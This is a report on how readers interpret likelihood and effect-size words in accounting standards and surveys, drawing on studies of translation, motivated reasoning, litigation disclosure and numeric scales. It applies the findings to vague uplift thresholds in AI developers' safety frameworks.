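The IFRS contain more than 40 expressions of uncertainty, according to Zhang and colleagues, and translators have to find an equivalent for each. In the German versions that Doupnik and Richter studied, the translators used "wahrscheinlich" for both "probable" and "likely". Elsewhere they translated "likely" as "voraussichtlich", which they also used for "expected". For "remote" they used a phrase meaning "probability extremely small", which may not be equivalent.

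Readers in two countries can disagree about a likelihood expression because of how it was translated or because they would interpret even the same English word differently. To separate these causes, Doupnik and Richter compared US accountants who read the expressions in English with German-speaking accountants who read them in either English or German. If the US and German-speaking accountants differ when both read English, translation cannot be the reason. If German speakers answer differently in English and in German, translation probably is the reason.

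Differences between groups of readers and differences introduced by translation can cancel out. According to Doupnik and Richter, US accountants put "virtually certain" at 91.75% on average, and German speakers reading it in English put it at 86.24%. But the German speakers put its translation, "so gut wie sicher", at 91.87%. A survey that compared only Americans reading English with Germans reading German would therefore have found almost no difference. The results for "remote" were similar.

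Doupnik and Richter found eight significant differences between the US accountants and those who read German. Six came from culture alone, one from translation alone and one from both. The six cultural differences involved only three English expressions: "expected", "not probable" and "no longer probable". Neither translation of "probable" produced a significant difference, which is reassuring for the main accounting threshold.

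Doupnik and Richter found almost no differences in how German, Swiss and Austrian accountants interpreted likelihood words, so nationality by itself seems to matter little among people who share a language. In later work, Doupnik found that German accountants interpreted "probable" more conservatively than US accountants across a range of accounting contexts.

The effect Doupnik and Richter attribute to culture may come partly from reading in a second language, since their German speakers who read English were reading a foreign language and the Americans were not. *Foreign language effect in accounting uncertainty expressions* (2023) reports two experiments in which using a foreign language changed how people interpreted phrases from accounting standards and reduced bias in their probability estimates. Salleh, Gardner and colleagues compared native Chinese and native English speakers studying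 accounting in English at British universities, and found that native language and culture did not explain differences in how the students read ten expressions in context. A shared education may therefore remove some of the gap, although finding no difference among students is weak evidence that none exists.

Translation had a larger effect in an experiment with accounting students in Taiwan. *Effects of Translation on Probability Judgments* found that the students interpreted nearly half of the IFRS expressions differently before and after translation. The effect was larger for negative expressions than for positive ones, and smaller for students who knew more accounting or better English. Trained accountants might therefore show less of it, but the survey of Korean and Australian accountants found a gap among professionals too.

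Readers who attach different percentages to a likelihood word may still account for a loss in the same way. *Cross-cultural Differences in Interpreting IAS 37 Probability Phrases* (Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) compared how US and Russian accounting students interpreted "probable", "more likely than not" and "remote". The two groups gave the words different percentages but were quite consistent in applying the tests for recording or disclosing a loss. This is further evidence that people's decisions can differ less than their questionnaire answers suggest.

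The prediction also applies to AI laws and frameworks that people read in more than one language. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses phrases such as "reasonably foreseeable" and has versions in all the official EU languages. A regulator reading one version and a developer reading another could attach different probabilities to the same provision. The Taiwanese results suggest that negative phrases such as "unlikely" would change more in translation than positive ones such as "likely". It is less clear whether these differences would alter any decision, given how consistently the US and Russian students applied the accounting tests.

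### Which way a phrase points

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead readers to different conclusions. A lawyer who writes "it is unlikely that the company will lose, because" will probably go on to explain why it should win. If she writes "there is a small chance that the company will lose, because", she will probably explain why it might lose. Psychologists call this property directionality, and Teigen and Brun did much of the early work on it. Teigen's recent review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), concludes that likelihood words convey both the strength of an expectation and information about the situation in which someone uses them.

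Accounting standards contain pairs of words that suggest similar probabilities but opposite outcomes. Zhang and colleagues point out that people put both "possible" and "uncertain" at about 41% to 45%, but take "possible" to mean that the event may happen and "uncertain" to mean that it may not. In their example, a manager told that one strategy's success is "somewhat possible" expects it to work, while a manager told that another strategy's success is "uncertain" expects it to fail. A survey that asks only for percentages would miss this difference.

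The probabilities that readers assign to a positive phrase and its negative also don't always add up to 100%. If "likely" means 70%, "unlikely" should logically mean 30%, but Doupnik and Richter report that such pairs added up to only about 85% in earlier psychology research. The US accountants in their own study came much closer, with "likely" and "unlikely" adding up to 98%. These accountants put "likely" at about 71%, so they must have put "unlikely" at about 27%. A reader who agreed with them about "likely" but followed the earlier pattern would put "unlikely" at about 14%.

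If the same split exists among readers of AI frameworks, a finding that a model is "unlikely" to have crossed a capability threshold could mean a 27% chance to one person and a 14% chance to another. Directionality should also affect readers who agree on the number. If evaluators put the chance that a model gives significant uplift at 15%, a senior executive told that uplift is "unlikely" would be more inclined to release the model on the usual terms than one told that there is "a small chance" of it. "Cannot rule out" also points towards the danger, so it should make readers more cautious than "unlikely" does, even when the evidence is the same.

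## Do incentives change how the words are read?

Unlike the auditors who answered the questionnaires, the manufacturer's preparers have a stake in what "probable" means, because $10 million of reported profit depends on it. This can affect their answer even if they are honest. People tend to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support a conclusion they already prefer, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

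Fanning (2011), in *Unintended Consequences of Lowering Disclosure Thresholds*, reviews this research and describes an experiment by Ditto and Lopez in which people took a fictitious medical test for an enzyme deficiency. Those who believed the test had found the deficiency took longer to accept the result, did more to recheck it, and later rated the test as less accurate than those who believed it had not. They held the unwelcome result to a stricter standard of proof, probably without noticing.

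The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who reason this way accept the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support to persuade "a dispassionate observer", which lets them keep seeing themselves as objective. A vague word makes such support easier to find. Under a 50% rule, a preparer who wanted to avoid recording the loss would have to dispute the lawyers' 60% estimate. Under the US rule, she can accept the estimate and conclude that "likely" means something closer to 70%. Many auditors with nothing to gain would also leave out the loss, so she can reach the answer that suits her employer and still believe that she has read the standard correctly.

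### Choosing a word instead of a number

Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, tested whether people bias probability assessments towards a preferred conclusion more when they use words than when they use numbers. Earlier research had found that people assess probabilities in much the same way in both forms. Piercey suspected that this would change if people had a reason to prefer one answer, and used an accounting task in which they commonly do. The verbal assessments were more biased towards the preferred conclusion than the numerical ones, yet people considered them easier to justify.

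Piercey's explanation is that people can redefine a phrase later. Someone who called a loss "somewhat possible" can say after it happens that the phrase always allowed for a fairly high chance. The new definition is still related to the old one, so they don't seem to have changed their position. Someone who wrote "20%" has less room to reinterpret it, although they can still point out that a 20% chance comes up one time in five.

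This may help explain why Du and Stevens's students, who had no reason to prefer a particular phrase, matched phrases to numbers so consistently. It also suggests that questionnaires given to disinterested readers could understate how much trouble likelihood words cause. However, Piercey studied the words people choose for their own assessments, whereas an accountant applying the FASB's rule has to interpret a word someone else chose. Other experiments are closer to that task.

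### Auditors with something to lose

An auditor is supposed to correct for a client's optimism, but the client pays the auditor. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, gave experienced auditors a case about customers' unpaid bills. The client wanted an aggressive reporting method, and the auditors had to decide whether to allow it or require a conservative one. The decision depended on whether the client could reasonably estimate how much it would fail to collect. Some auditors applied SFAS 5 and others applied SFAS 77.

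The researchers also varied the exposure of the auditors' own firm to fines, lawsuits and reputational damage, describing it as either moderate or high. According to Fanning, auditors under both standards tended to favour the client's aggressive method when the exposure was moderate and the conservative method when it was high. In each case, they justified their choice by how they interpreted "reasonably estimable".

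So the incentive could shift the interpretation either way, and it led to more caution when a mistake would be expensive for the firm. However, the experiment concerned the estimate test for recording a loss, not the word "probable". Auditors may also have deliberately acted in their firm's interests and then picked a justification. Fanning notes that it is hard to separate this from unconscious bias in studies of auditors and tax advisers, because the conclusion they prefer is also the profitable one.

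Uncertainty about the probability may leave more room for interpretation. If a lawyer puts the chance of losing between 40% and 80%, a preparer can favour one end of the range as well as one reading of the likelihood word. Nelson and Kinney (1997) studied this kind of uncertainty in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Loss Contingency Reporting Judgments* by asking auditors and users of accounts how an audit report should refer to a possible loss.

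Fanning describes several other experiments that bear on how an organisation might make the problem better or worse:

- Wilks told auditors which way a partner in their firm was leaning, either before or after they evaluated 20 pieces of evidence about a client's survival. Those who heard first judged both the individual pieces and the overall question more as the partner would have liked.
- Kadous and colleagues required auditors to assess the quality of the available accounting methods before choosing one. Regulators had expected this to make auditors more independent, but it made them more likely to accept the client's aggressive method.
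- Ng and Shankar found that the same quality assessment could reduce agreement with the client if the audit firm's technical department had explicitly recommended a different method.

Asking a motivated person for more analysis may therefore give them more material to justify the answer they want, unless someone else has already narrowed the range of defensible answers. Tightening the wording may not be enough. Cuccia and colleagues found that tax advisers used vagueness in the facts, as well as in the standard, to justify what their client wanted. Zhou (2018), in *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment*, describes motivated reasoning as common in auditing and the evidence on how to reduce it as limited.

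### Investors reading the same lawsuit

Fanning's own experiment gives better evidence of bias in readers, because the participants could not profit from a biased answer. She recruited 150 people taking MBA courses and asked them to assess a fictional drug company. "Long" investors picked one of two companies and would receive $15 if it did better than the other and $5 if it did worse. For "short" investors, who bet on a company's decline, the payments were reversed. Prospective investors had no position and received $10 regardless. All participants then saw the same financial statements and rated, from 0 to 10, the likelihood of a material loss from the lawsuits in the notes.

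One group of each type read about a single lawsuit, which the company described as "reasonably possible" to cause a material loss. A second group also read about three lawsuits with a "slightly more than remote" chance of doing so, as the FASB's abandoned 2008 proposal would have required. A third group read about the same four lawsuits in a version that favoured the company. It stressed how often drug companies get sued and how low the disclosure threshold was, and it put the most serious lawsuit in the middle without a label. The average ratings were:

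| Investor | One lawsuit | Four lawsuits, plain version | Four lawsuits, favourable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4.92 | 4.95 | 4.75 |
| Prospective | 6.73 | 5.54 | 4.93 |
| Short | 7.18 | 7.43 | 4.76 |

Long and short investors read the same facts and the same likelihood words, but their ratings in the first column differ by more than two points. Their pay depended on the company's performance, not on their ratings, so they had no reason to misreport their views. But no group received a percentage instead of "reasonably possible", so the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from the vagueness of the phrase.

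In the second column, prospective investors lowered their ratings when weak lawsuits were added, apparently because the weak cases made the whole list look less serious. But adding lawsuits cannot reduce the chance of losing at least one. If the main lawsuit has a 50% chance of causing a loss and three independent ones have 15% each, the overall chance rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.85³, or about 69%. The evidence for the drop in ratings is modest, with fewer than 20 prospective investors in each group and a p-value of 0.04 on a one-tailed test. *Unintended consequences of lowering disclosure thresholds* (Fanning, Agoglia and Piercey) also reports this dilution effect.

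The favourable version had a larger effect, at least on short investors, whose average rating fell from 7.43 to 4.76. Each lawsuit still had its correct likelihood phrase, so a company can influence how investors see a risk without changing the words the standard governs.

### What companies disclosed before they lost

If incentives affect real accounts, some large losses should appear without much warning. *Litigation Disclosures Under SFAS No. 5* (Fesler and Hagler, 1989) looked at actual lawsuits and reported that companies differed considerably in how they interpreted and applied the standard. According to *The scale and scope of corporate litigation exposure* (Billings, Petrovits and Wang, 2021), both that study and *Are Revisions to SFAS No. 5 Needed* (Desir, Fanning and Pfeiffer, 2010) found that companies do not always disclose a material lawsuit in the period just before it ends.

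*Disclosure of contingent legal liabilities* (Hennes, 2014) found that companies disclosing employment discrimination lawsuits gave little quantitative detail about expected losses. The wording was more informative. A loss was more likely, and tended to be larger, when a company said that it could not estimate the loss or that it was willing to consider settling. An investor who read "cannot estimate" as neutral would therefore have underestimated the risk.

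Studies that take their cases from company accounts leave out lawsuits that no company mentioned. Billings and colleagues started from federal court records and found 75,421 lawsuits against public companies between 2006 and 2016. Counting each company in each lawsuit separately gave 90,255 chances to disclose. Companies disclosed the lawsuit in 3.0% of these, and in 7.2% of the cases they went on to lose in court. *Insights on the Incidence, Disclosure, and Risk of Corporate Litigation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) extended the work to 178,334 lawsuits filed up to 2021. The disclosure rate for lost cases fell from 11.0% in 2010 to 4.4% in 2020. Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed US companies tell investors, sent fewer letters questioning companies about legal risks.

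Many of the lawsuits behind these rates were probably too small to matter to investors or had only a remote chance of succeeding, and Billings and colleagues warn against treating the 3% as proof of insufficient disclosure. *CEOs’ Legal Expertise and Strategic Disclosures of Litigation Loss Contingencies* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2021) found that companies disclosed almost all material cases before they ended. Its sample came from company filings between 1993 and 2016, so it could have missed cases that companies never mentioned. Still, the two results are consistent if companies usually disclose their important lawsuits and leave out the rest.

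Chen and colleagues distinguish disclosing a lawsuit from warning that it may be expensive. They count a disclosure as a warning if the company says the effect could be material, estimates the loss, or reveals that it has recorded one. Chief executives with legal training disclosed lawsuits earlier than other chief executives, but were less likely to give a warning before a material settlement. The difference in warnings was concentrated in the cases with the largest settlements.

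The SEC sometimes brings cases against companies that warn investors of a potential loss too late. The US Department of Justice investigated whether the drug company Mylan had overcharged Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, for its EpiPen allergy injectors. Mylan announced a $465 million settlement in October 2016. The SEC later charged it with failing to disclose the potential loss in time, and in September 2019 Mylan agreed to pay $30 million to settle. Because that case settled without a trial, no court decided whether Mylan's staff had misjudged the odds of a loss or had judged them correctly and kept quiet.

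### Why companies keep quiet

Apart from any wish to report higher profits, companies have reason to stay silent because disclosure can help the people suing them. If the manufacturer discloses that it expects to lose $10 million, the former customer has little reason to settle for less. Even an accrual without an explanation shows that management considers a loss probable. Billings and colleagues add that disclosure may encourage similar lawsuits. Opposing lawyers do want this information, and Barrett (2002) devoted a law journal article to it, *Opportunities for Obtaining and Using Litigation Reserves and Disclosures*.

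In Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *ABA Urges FASB US Litigation Differs Don't Amend SFAS 5*, a representative of an American Bar Association task force also argued that many predictions about lawsuits will turn out to be wrong, and that a company that publishes one may then face claims that it misled investors. According to Treasury & Risk's *Protesters Pen Comments on Amending FAS 5* (2008), 207 of the 231 letters that the FASB received about its proposal for wider disclosure were critical.

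The SEC has made some allowance for these concerns. The law firm Benesch reports that the SEC's chief accountant said a company may state that it cannot make an estimate "with confidence". The firm adds that the SEC may still question the company if a settlement follows.

### Why surprise losses don't prove bad faith

A researcher who starts with large losses and looks back for warnings will find some missing even if every company was honest and accurate. Suppose a company faces 1,000 lawsuits, all large enough to matter, and estimates its chances correctly. It gives 900 of them a 4% chance of loss, considers those remote and says nothing. It gives the other 100 a 60% chance and discloses them. On average, it will lose 36 of the first group and 60 of the second, so more than a third of its 96 expected losses will come without warning.

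Regulators have the same difficulty when they start from the outcome. SEC staff ask questions when they see a settlement that earlier filings did not mention, according to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *NYC Bar Program Litigation Contingency Reporting*. Billings and colleagues quote a commentator on the SEC's case against General Motors, which had suddenly settled a lawsuit over faulty ignition switches. The commentator paraphrased the SEC as complaining that the company seemed to be "going from remote to probable in the blink of an eye". Such a jump is suspicious, but an unexpected ruling or a new document can change the odds quickly, and a company may settle a case it expects to win because fighting it would be expensive.

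A fairer test would start with every lawsuit that a company called remote and count how many it lost. If the company in the example lost 15% of its 900 silent cases instead of 4%, its judgements were too optimistic. Outsiders can't run this test because companies don't publish the odds they assign. Even a bad result wouldn't show whether the staff were biased, dishonest or just poor at predicting.

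Comparing companies that have different incentives gives better evidence than collecting surprises. Billings and colleagues found that companies with more debt were less likely to disclose lawsuits, particularly those they later lost, and suggest that some were hiding losses to look less risky to lenders. Companies were also more likely to disclose a new lawsuit if the SEC had recently commented on their litigation disclosures. Neither comparison can fully account for differences in the lawsuits, but together with the results on chief executives they make it likely that incentives affect what companies disclose. The evidence is weaker on how people read the words, because a chief executive who stays silent to avoid helping an opponent may still know that the loss is probable.

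### The developer's stake in the answer

An AI developer that judges its own model is in a similar position to preparers. If its staff call the measured uplift "significant", the company has to pay for more safeguards and may fall behind competitors while it delays a release. "Significant" is vague, so staff have the same room to interpret it as preparers have with "probable". They also usually know which answer would be convenient before they look at the evidence, like the auditors in Wilks's experiment who heard the partner's view first. This applies to anyone at the company whose opinion counts as evidence, including the employees Anthropic has surveyed about its models.

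Some incentives favour caution over release. A developer could face lawsuits, regulation and lasting damage to its reputation if its model helped someone to kill people, and many of its staff may care about preventing that for its own sake. Hackenbrack and Nelson's auditors became more conservative when their firm had more to lose. Whether a developer does the same probably depends on how likely its staff think it is that someone would discover a mistake, and how soon. The losses from a delay are immediate and fairly certain by comparison.

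None of these experiments tested AI developers, and none of the studies of company accounts covered developers' safety decisions. The research shows that developers are exposed to motivated reasoning, but not that it has changed any determination. If an attacker later made effective use of a model that its developer had placed below a threshold, that would not show whether the developer had been biased or had made a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong.

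## Do numbers work better than words?

If one auditor reads "probable" as 55% and another reads it as 85%, printing a number next to the word could help. *Improving consistency in interpreting SFAS 5 probability phrases* (Du, Stevens and McEnroe, 2011) found that adding the corresponding numerical values to the FASB's terms reduced the variation between people's interpretations. Starting from the number also seems to help. When accounting students matched 11 probabilities to SFAS 5 phrases, Du and Stevens could easily identify the points at which the students moved to disclosure and then to accrual.

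Numbers can also change what readers conclude. Capriotti and Waldrup (2005), in *Miscommunication Of Uncertainties In Financial Statements*, asked 81 loan officers at a regional bank to rate the risk of lending to a financially strong manufacturer, from 0 (no risk) to 5 (more than the bank allows). The officers then learned that the company was facing a lawsuit, and rated the risk again. Each officer read either one of the FASB's terms or a percentage range for the chance of losing. On average, their ratings rose by these amounts:

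| Chance of losing the lawsuit | Officers who read the word | Officers who read the range |
|---|---|---|
| "Remote" or 10–20% | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| "Reasonably possible" or 50–70% | 1.43 | 1.80 |
| "Probable" or 70–90% | 0.66 | 1.43 |

The ranges caused significantly more concern than the words, but they made no difference to whether the officers would grant the loan. Capriotti and Waldrup report no evidence that the vague words harm decisions. However, each group had only 13 to 16 people answering a yes-or-no question, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Numbers increased agreement among the officers only slightly. The standard deviation of their ratings was about a tenth smaller for the two higher levels and no different for the lowest.

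"Probable" worried the officers less than "reasonably possible" did. In later phone interviews, some explained that they had assumed the company had already recorded a probable loss, as the FASB's rule normally requires. They had used the word to infer something about the accounts as well as the odds.

The ranges came from Reimers's auditors, so none of them covers a loss with a 30% chance, which the FASB's definitions treat as reasonably possible. Whoever adds numbers to an existing rule has to decide whether to follow the rule's intended meaning or the meaning its readers usually give it.

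### Two scales with numbers

Two large organisations outside accounting have already made that decision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a fixed list of likelihood phrases. US intelligence analysts use another list, from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

| IPCC phrase | Probability | ICD 203 phrase | Probability |
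|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

ICD 203 also allows "probable" as a synonym for "likely" and "remote" for "almost no chance". An intelligence analyst would therefore call the manufacturer's 60% chance of losing its lawsuit "probable", while an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". The FASB defines "probable" as "likely", so the manufacturer would record the $10 million if the FASB borrowed the ICD 203 scale, but not if it borrowed the IPCC scale.

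### Where the number has to appear

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of what each phrase means, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each phrase. With the range in the sentence, 41% of best estimates fell outside the IPCC's official range, compared with 53% in the other two groups combined. Without the range in the sentence, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Adding it lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%.

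Budescu (2016), in a note for an IPCC meeting, reports that a 2014 trial again found a closer match when the ranges appeared in the text.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the likelihood phrases in ICD 203 by showing 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports. It scored how far each reader's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. This method penalises readers for giving narrow ranges. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% scores only 60%, although the whole range lies within the official 55–80%. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) therefore rescored the data by the share of each reader's range that fell inside the official one.

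| What readers saw | Overlap, original score | Overlap, rescored | Best estimates in the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Word with a link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Word with the range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The first and last columns are from Wintle and colleagues, and the middle one is from Mandel and Irwin. On every measure, the brackets helped far more than the link. Fewer than half of the people given the link clicked it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight statements. A definition in a glossary or an appendix may therefore have little effect on how people read the word in the text.

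The gain was larger for ICD 203 than for the IPCC scale. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the IPCC's bands confuse readers because they overlap. A reader who sees "over 66%" may wonder whether "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins. They cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which readers' estimates shifted less towards 50% when the range showed both ends, such as 66–100%. Different samples and scoring methods could also explain part of the difference.

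None of these readers had to use either scale in their work, so accountants or AI evaluators who used one every day might follow it more closely. But training doesn't guarantee that the people who write the reports will use a scale consistently. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) notes criticism that IPCC authors applied their own framework inconsistently.

Keeping the word next to the number may also have a drawback, because readers may still partly follow the word. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on medicine leaflets. In one study, 120 patients put the chance of a "common" side effect at 34.2% on average, but at 8.1% when they read the equivalent number. In a trial with 339 people, adding a word to the number raised estimates for every side effect the researchers asked about,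 although only four of the increases were statistically significant.

### Choosing better words

An organisation that won't use numbers can still choose words that people interpret more consistently, as Amer and colleagues did for their five-step scale. Two of the scale's phrases, "as likely as not" and "more likely than not", refer directly to 50%, and other evidence supports using such phrases. Shying's auditors varied less on "more likely than not" than on "probable". When Wintle and colleagues asked people what each ICD 203 phrase meant out of context, the answers for "roughly even chance" matched the official range almost perfectly.

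"Possible" is a poor choice of likelihood word. Mosteller and Youtz's review of 20 studies, cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), found that different groups of people broadly agreed on the meaning of most of the 52 expressions it covered, with "possible" the notable exception. Using a language model to interpret the words would not avoid the problem, because earlier work cited in the 2026 paper, which studies how language models interpret these words, found that a model's interpretation also depends on how plausible it rates the statement.

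Readers disagree more about what negative likelihood words mean than about positive ones. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Negative words can also make a scientist seem to disagree with colleagues. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, readers put "unlikely" at 19% and "a small probability" at 15%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 53% thought a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 26% for "a small probability".

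In a later experiment, Juanchich and colleagues also tested the range "10–33%". Both the range and "a small probability" drew readers' attention to the chance that the event would happen, while "unlikely" drew it to the chance that it wouldn't. A range may therefore be a better way than "unlikely" to warn people of an improbable disaster, although this one did not make readers more concerned about climate change.

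### Disagreement that a definition leaves in place

Two people can accept the same definition of "probable" and still disagree about the odds. Suppose the manufacturer's lawyers decline to give a percentage, and three people read the file and form their own estimates:

| Person | Estimated chance of loss | Cut-off for "probable" | Records the $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 60% | 50% | Yes |
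| Finance director | 60% | 70% | No |
| Auditor | 45% | 50% | No |

The controller disagrees with the finance director only about the cut-off, and with the auditor only about the estimate. If the standard defined "probable" as more than 50%, the finance director would record the loss but the auditor still would not. The definition would settle the finance director's disagreement with the controller but expose one with the auditor, who had been leaving out the loss for a different reason.

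How much a definition reduces disagreement depends on how widely people's estimates vary. The cut-offs of Shying's auditors had a standard deviation of 13.23 percentage points. Suppose people's estimates for the same case follow a bell curve with standard deviation *e*, and their estimates and cut-offs are unrelated. The combined standard deviation is then √(13.23² + *e*²). For cases spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the percentage on which two people disagree is roughly 1.13 times the combined standard deviation. A definition that everyone applied exactly would reduce the combined standard deviation to *e*.

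| Standard deviation of estimates | Cases in dispute without a definition | Cases in dispute with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15% | 0% |
| 5 points | 16% | 6% |
| 10 points | 19% | 11% |
| 20 points | 27% | 23% |

The definition removes about two-fifths of the disagreements if estimates vary by 10 points, but only about a sixth if they vary by 20. These spreads are assumptions, but estimates probably vary most when the evidence is thin, as it is early in a lawsuit or when evaluators test a model for an ability they have never measured. The table also overstates the definition's benefit, because many readers in the trials did not follow the official range even when they could see it.

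When a number replaces the likelihood word, someone who wants a convenient answer can still bias the probability estimate, much as the tax advisers in Cuccia's study took advantage of vague facts.

Stating estimates as numbers at least makes this kind of disagreement easier to handle. The controller's 60% and the auditor's 45% average to 52.5%, whereas "probable" and "reasonably possible" have no average. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Across four experiments, those who received numbers gave significantly more accurate and coherent answers than those who received words.

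The event itself may also be vague. Budescu and colleagues recommend defining it as precisely as possible before giving it a probability. Their example is an IPCC statement that a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation is very unlikely. Readers may disagree about which changes are large and abrupt, as well as what "very unlikely" means. If an AI developer wrote that significant uplift was "unlikely (20–45%)", the range would clarify "unlikely" but not "significant".

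### The case for words

Vague wording is often deliberate. According to Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), it is common in US national security, where the Department of Homeland Security sorts terrorist threats into tiers such as "elevated" and "imminent" that have no clear numerical equivalents. People tend to prefer giving their own estimates in words but receiving other people's in numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe a survey of 442 students that found this pattern, and attribute it to the flexibility that words give whoever prepares the information. That flexibility helps honest preparers who are unsure, but it also helps those who want to obscure a risk.

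The main objection to numbers is false precision. A lawyer who says "60%" may seem to have calculated a figure that is really a guess. She could give a range instead, and Budescu and colleagues recommend matching its width to the strength of the evidence. In their experiment, readers who saw a narrow range next to "very likely" gave a range of their own about 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for those who saw the IPCC's standard range. The lawyer could also state her confidence in the estimate separately, for example "about 60%, with low confidence because we have not seen the other side's documents."

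Ranges are hard to use in rules with a threshold. If the lawyer estimates a 40–80% chance of a loss and the cut-off for recording it is 50%, the rule has to specify whether the midpoint, the top or the bottom of the range counts. That choice depends on which mistake is worse, and a safety rule might reasonably use the end of the range that implies more danger.

According to Budescu and colleagues, the IPCC chose words partly because the sources of some uncertainties are hard to measure, and because a word can cover disagreement among a report's authors. They reply that readers probably vary more than the authors do. A quarter of their volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70% in a statement about past temperatures, and Budescu and colleagues doubt that the IPCC's authors meant anything so low.

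Experience can also reduce resistance to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in which Barnes had his Canadian intelligence unit add a score out of ten to its likelihood words, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff objected at first that numbers would look scientific, but Barnes reported that they got used to them and paid more attention to the judgements behind the numbers. Because he was reporting on his own programme and had no comparison group, the trial is better evidence that an organisation can use numbers than that numbers improve its judgements.

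Legal exposure is harder to dismiss. If the manufacturer publishes a 60% chance of losing, the former customer can use that figure in settlement talks. But a standard can define its cut-off numerically without requiring anyone to publish an estimate. The IASB already does this by defining "probable" as more likely than not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies could disclose the percentage they attach to a word. The manufacturer might say that it treats losses above 65% as probable, which would help investors interpret its accounts but be less useful to the former customer than an estimate for the case. They concede that companies would have little motivation to do so.

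## Which vague words do AI safety frameworks rely on?

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all set a threshold for help with biological weapons, but none defines it with a number. The companies describe the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "substantial" and leave their staff to judge whether a model's effect is large enough to meet the threshold.

The wording changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, its fifth version that year. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds in the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026),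 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. But OpenAI was still using the old thresholds on 1 September, when it classified a new model in *Path to Astra*.

### The deciding words

The frameworks contain likelihood words, but they also rely on effect-size words, for how much difference a model makes, and evidence-standard words, for how strong the proof must be. An effect also has to be measured against a baseline. The table gives the main examples.

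| Developer | Likelihood words | Effect-size words | Evidence-standard words | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "plausible", "seems likely" | "significantly help", "dramatic acceleration" | "strong argument" | The best AI models of 2023 (novel weapons only) |
| OpenAI | "plausible chance", "appears likely" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "confident", "rigorously confirm" | Tools of 2021; its researchers in 2024 |
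| Google | "very unlikely", "material risk" | "sufficient uplift", "substantially accelerating" | "cannot rule out" | No generative AI; "historical rates" |
| Meta | "reasonably likely" | "substantially contribute", "significantly less cost" | "defensible evidence", "reasonable confidence" | No frontier AI; "historical rates" |

### How much help is too much

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use them. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means the help must go beyond what novices could have managed without the model. Meta rates a model as high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, such as a small group with little skill succeeding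 at complex laboratory work.

All three thresholds depend on the size of an effect, so the accounting research applies to them only indirectly. Doupnik and Richter found that US accountants put "probable" at about 71%, but we can't infer from this how many percentage points of uplift a biologist would call significant. Trained readers may well disagree about "significantly" as much as they do about "probable", but that is a prediction by analogy. The closest accounting experiment is probably Hackenbrack and Nelson's, because "reasonably estimable" is not a likelihood word either, and auditors' interpretation of it shifted with their firm's exposure.

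Effect-size words such as "significantly help" also have no agreed unit, whereas everyone who reads "probable" is at least thinking of a point between 0% and 100%. In the hypothetical planning exercise from the first section, the model raised volunteers' average score from 20% to 35%. Suppose that nobody in either group produced a complete, workable plan. A reader who measures help by the average score would see a large effect, but one who counts the people who could carry out an attack would see none. A third reader, trained in statistics, might take "significantly" to mean that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, which is separate from whether it is large.

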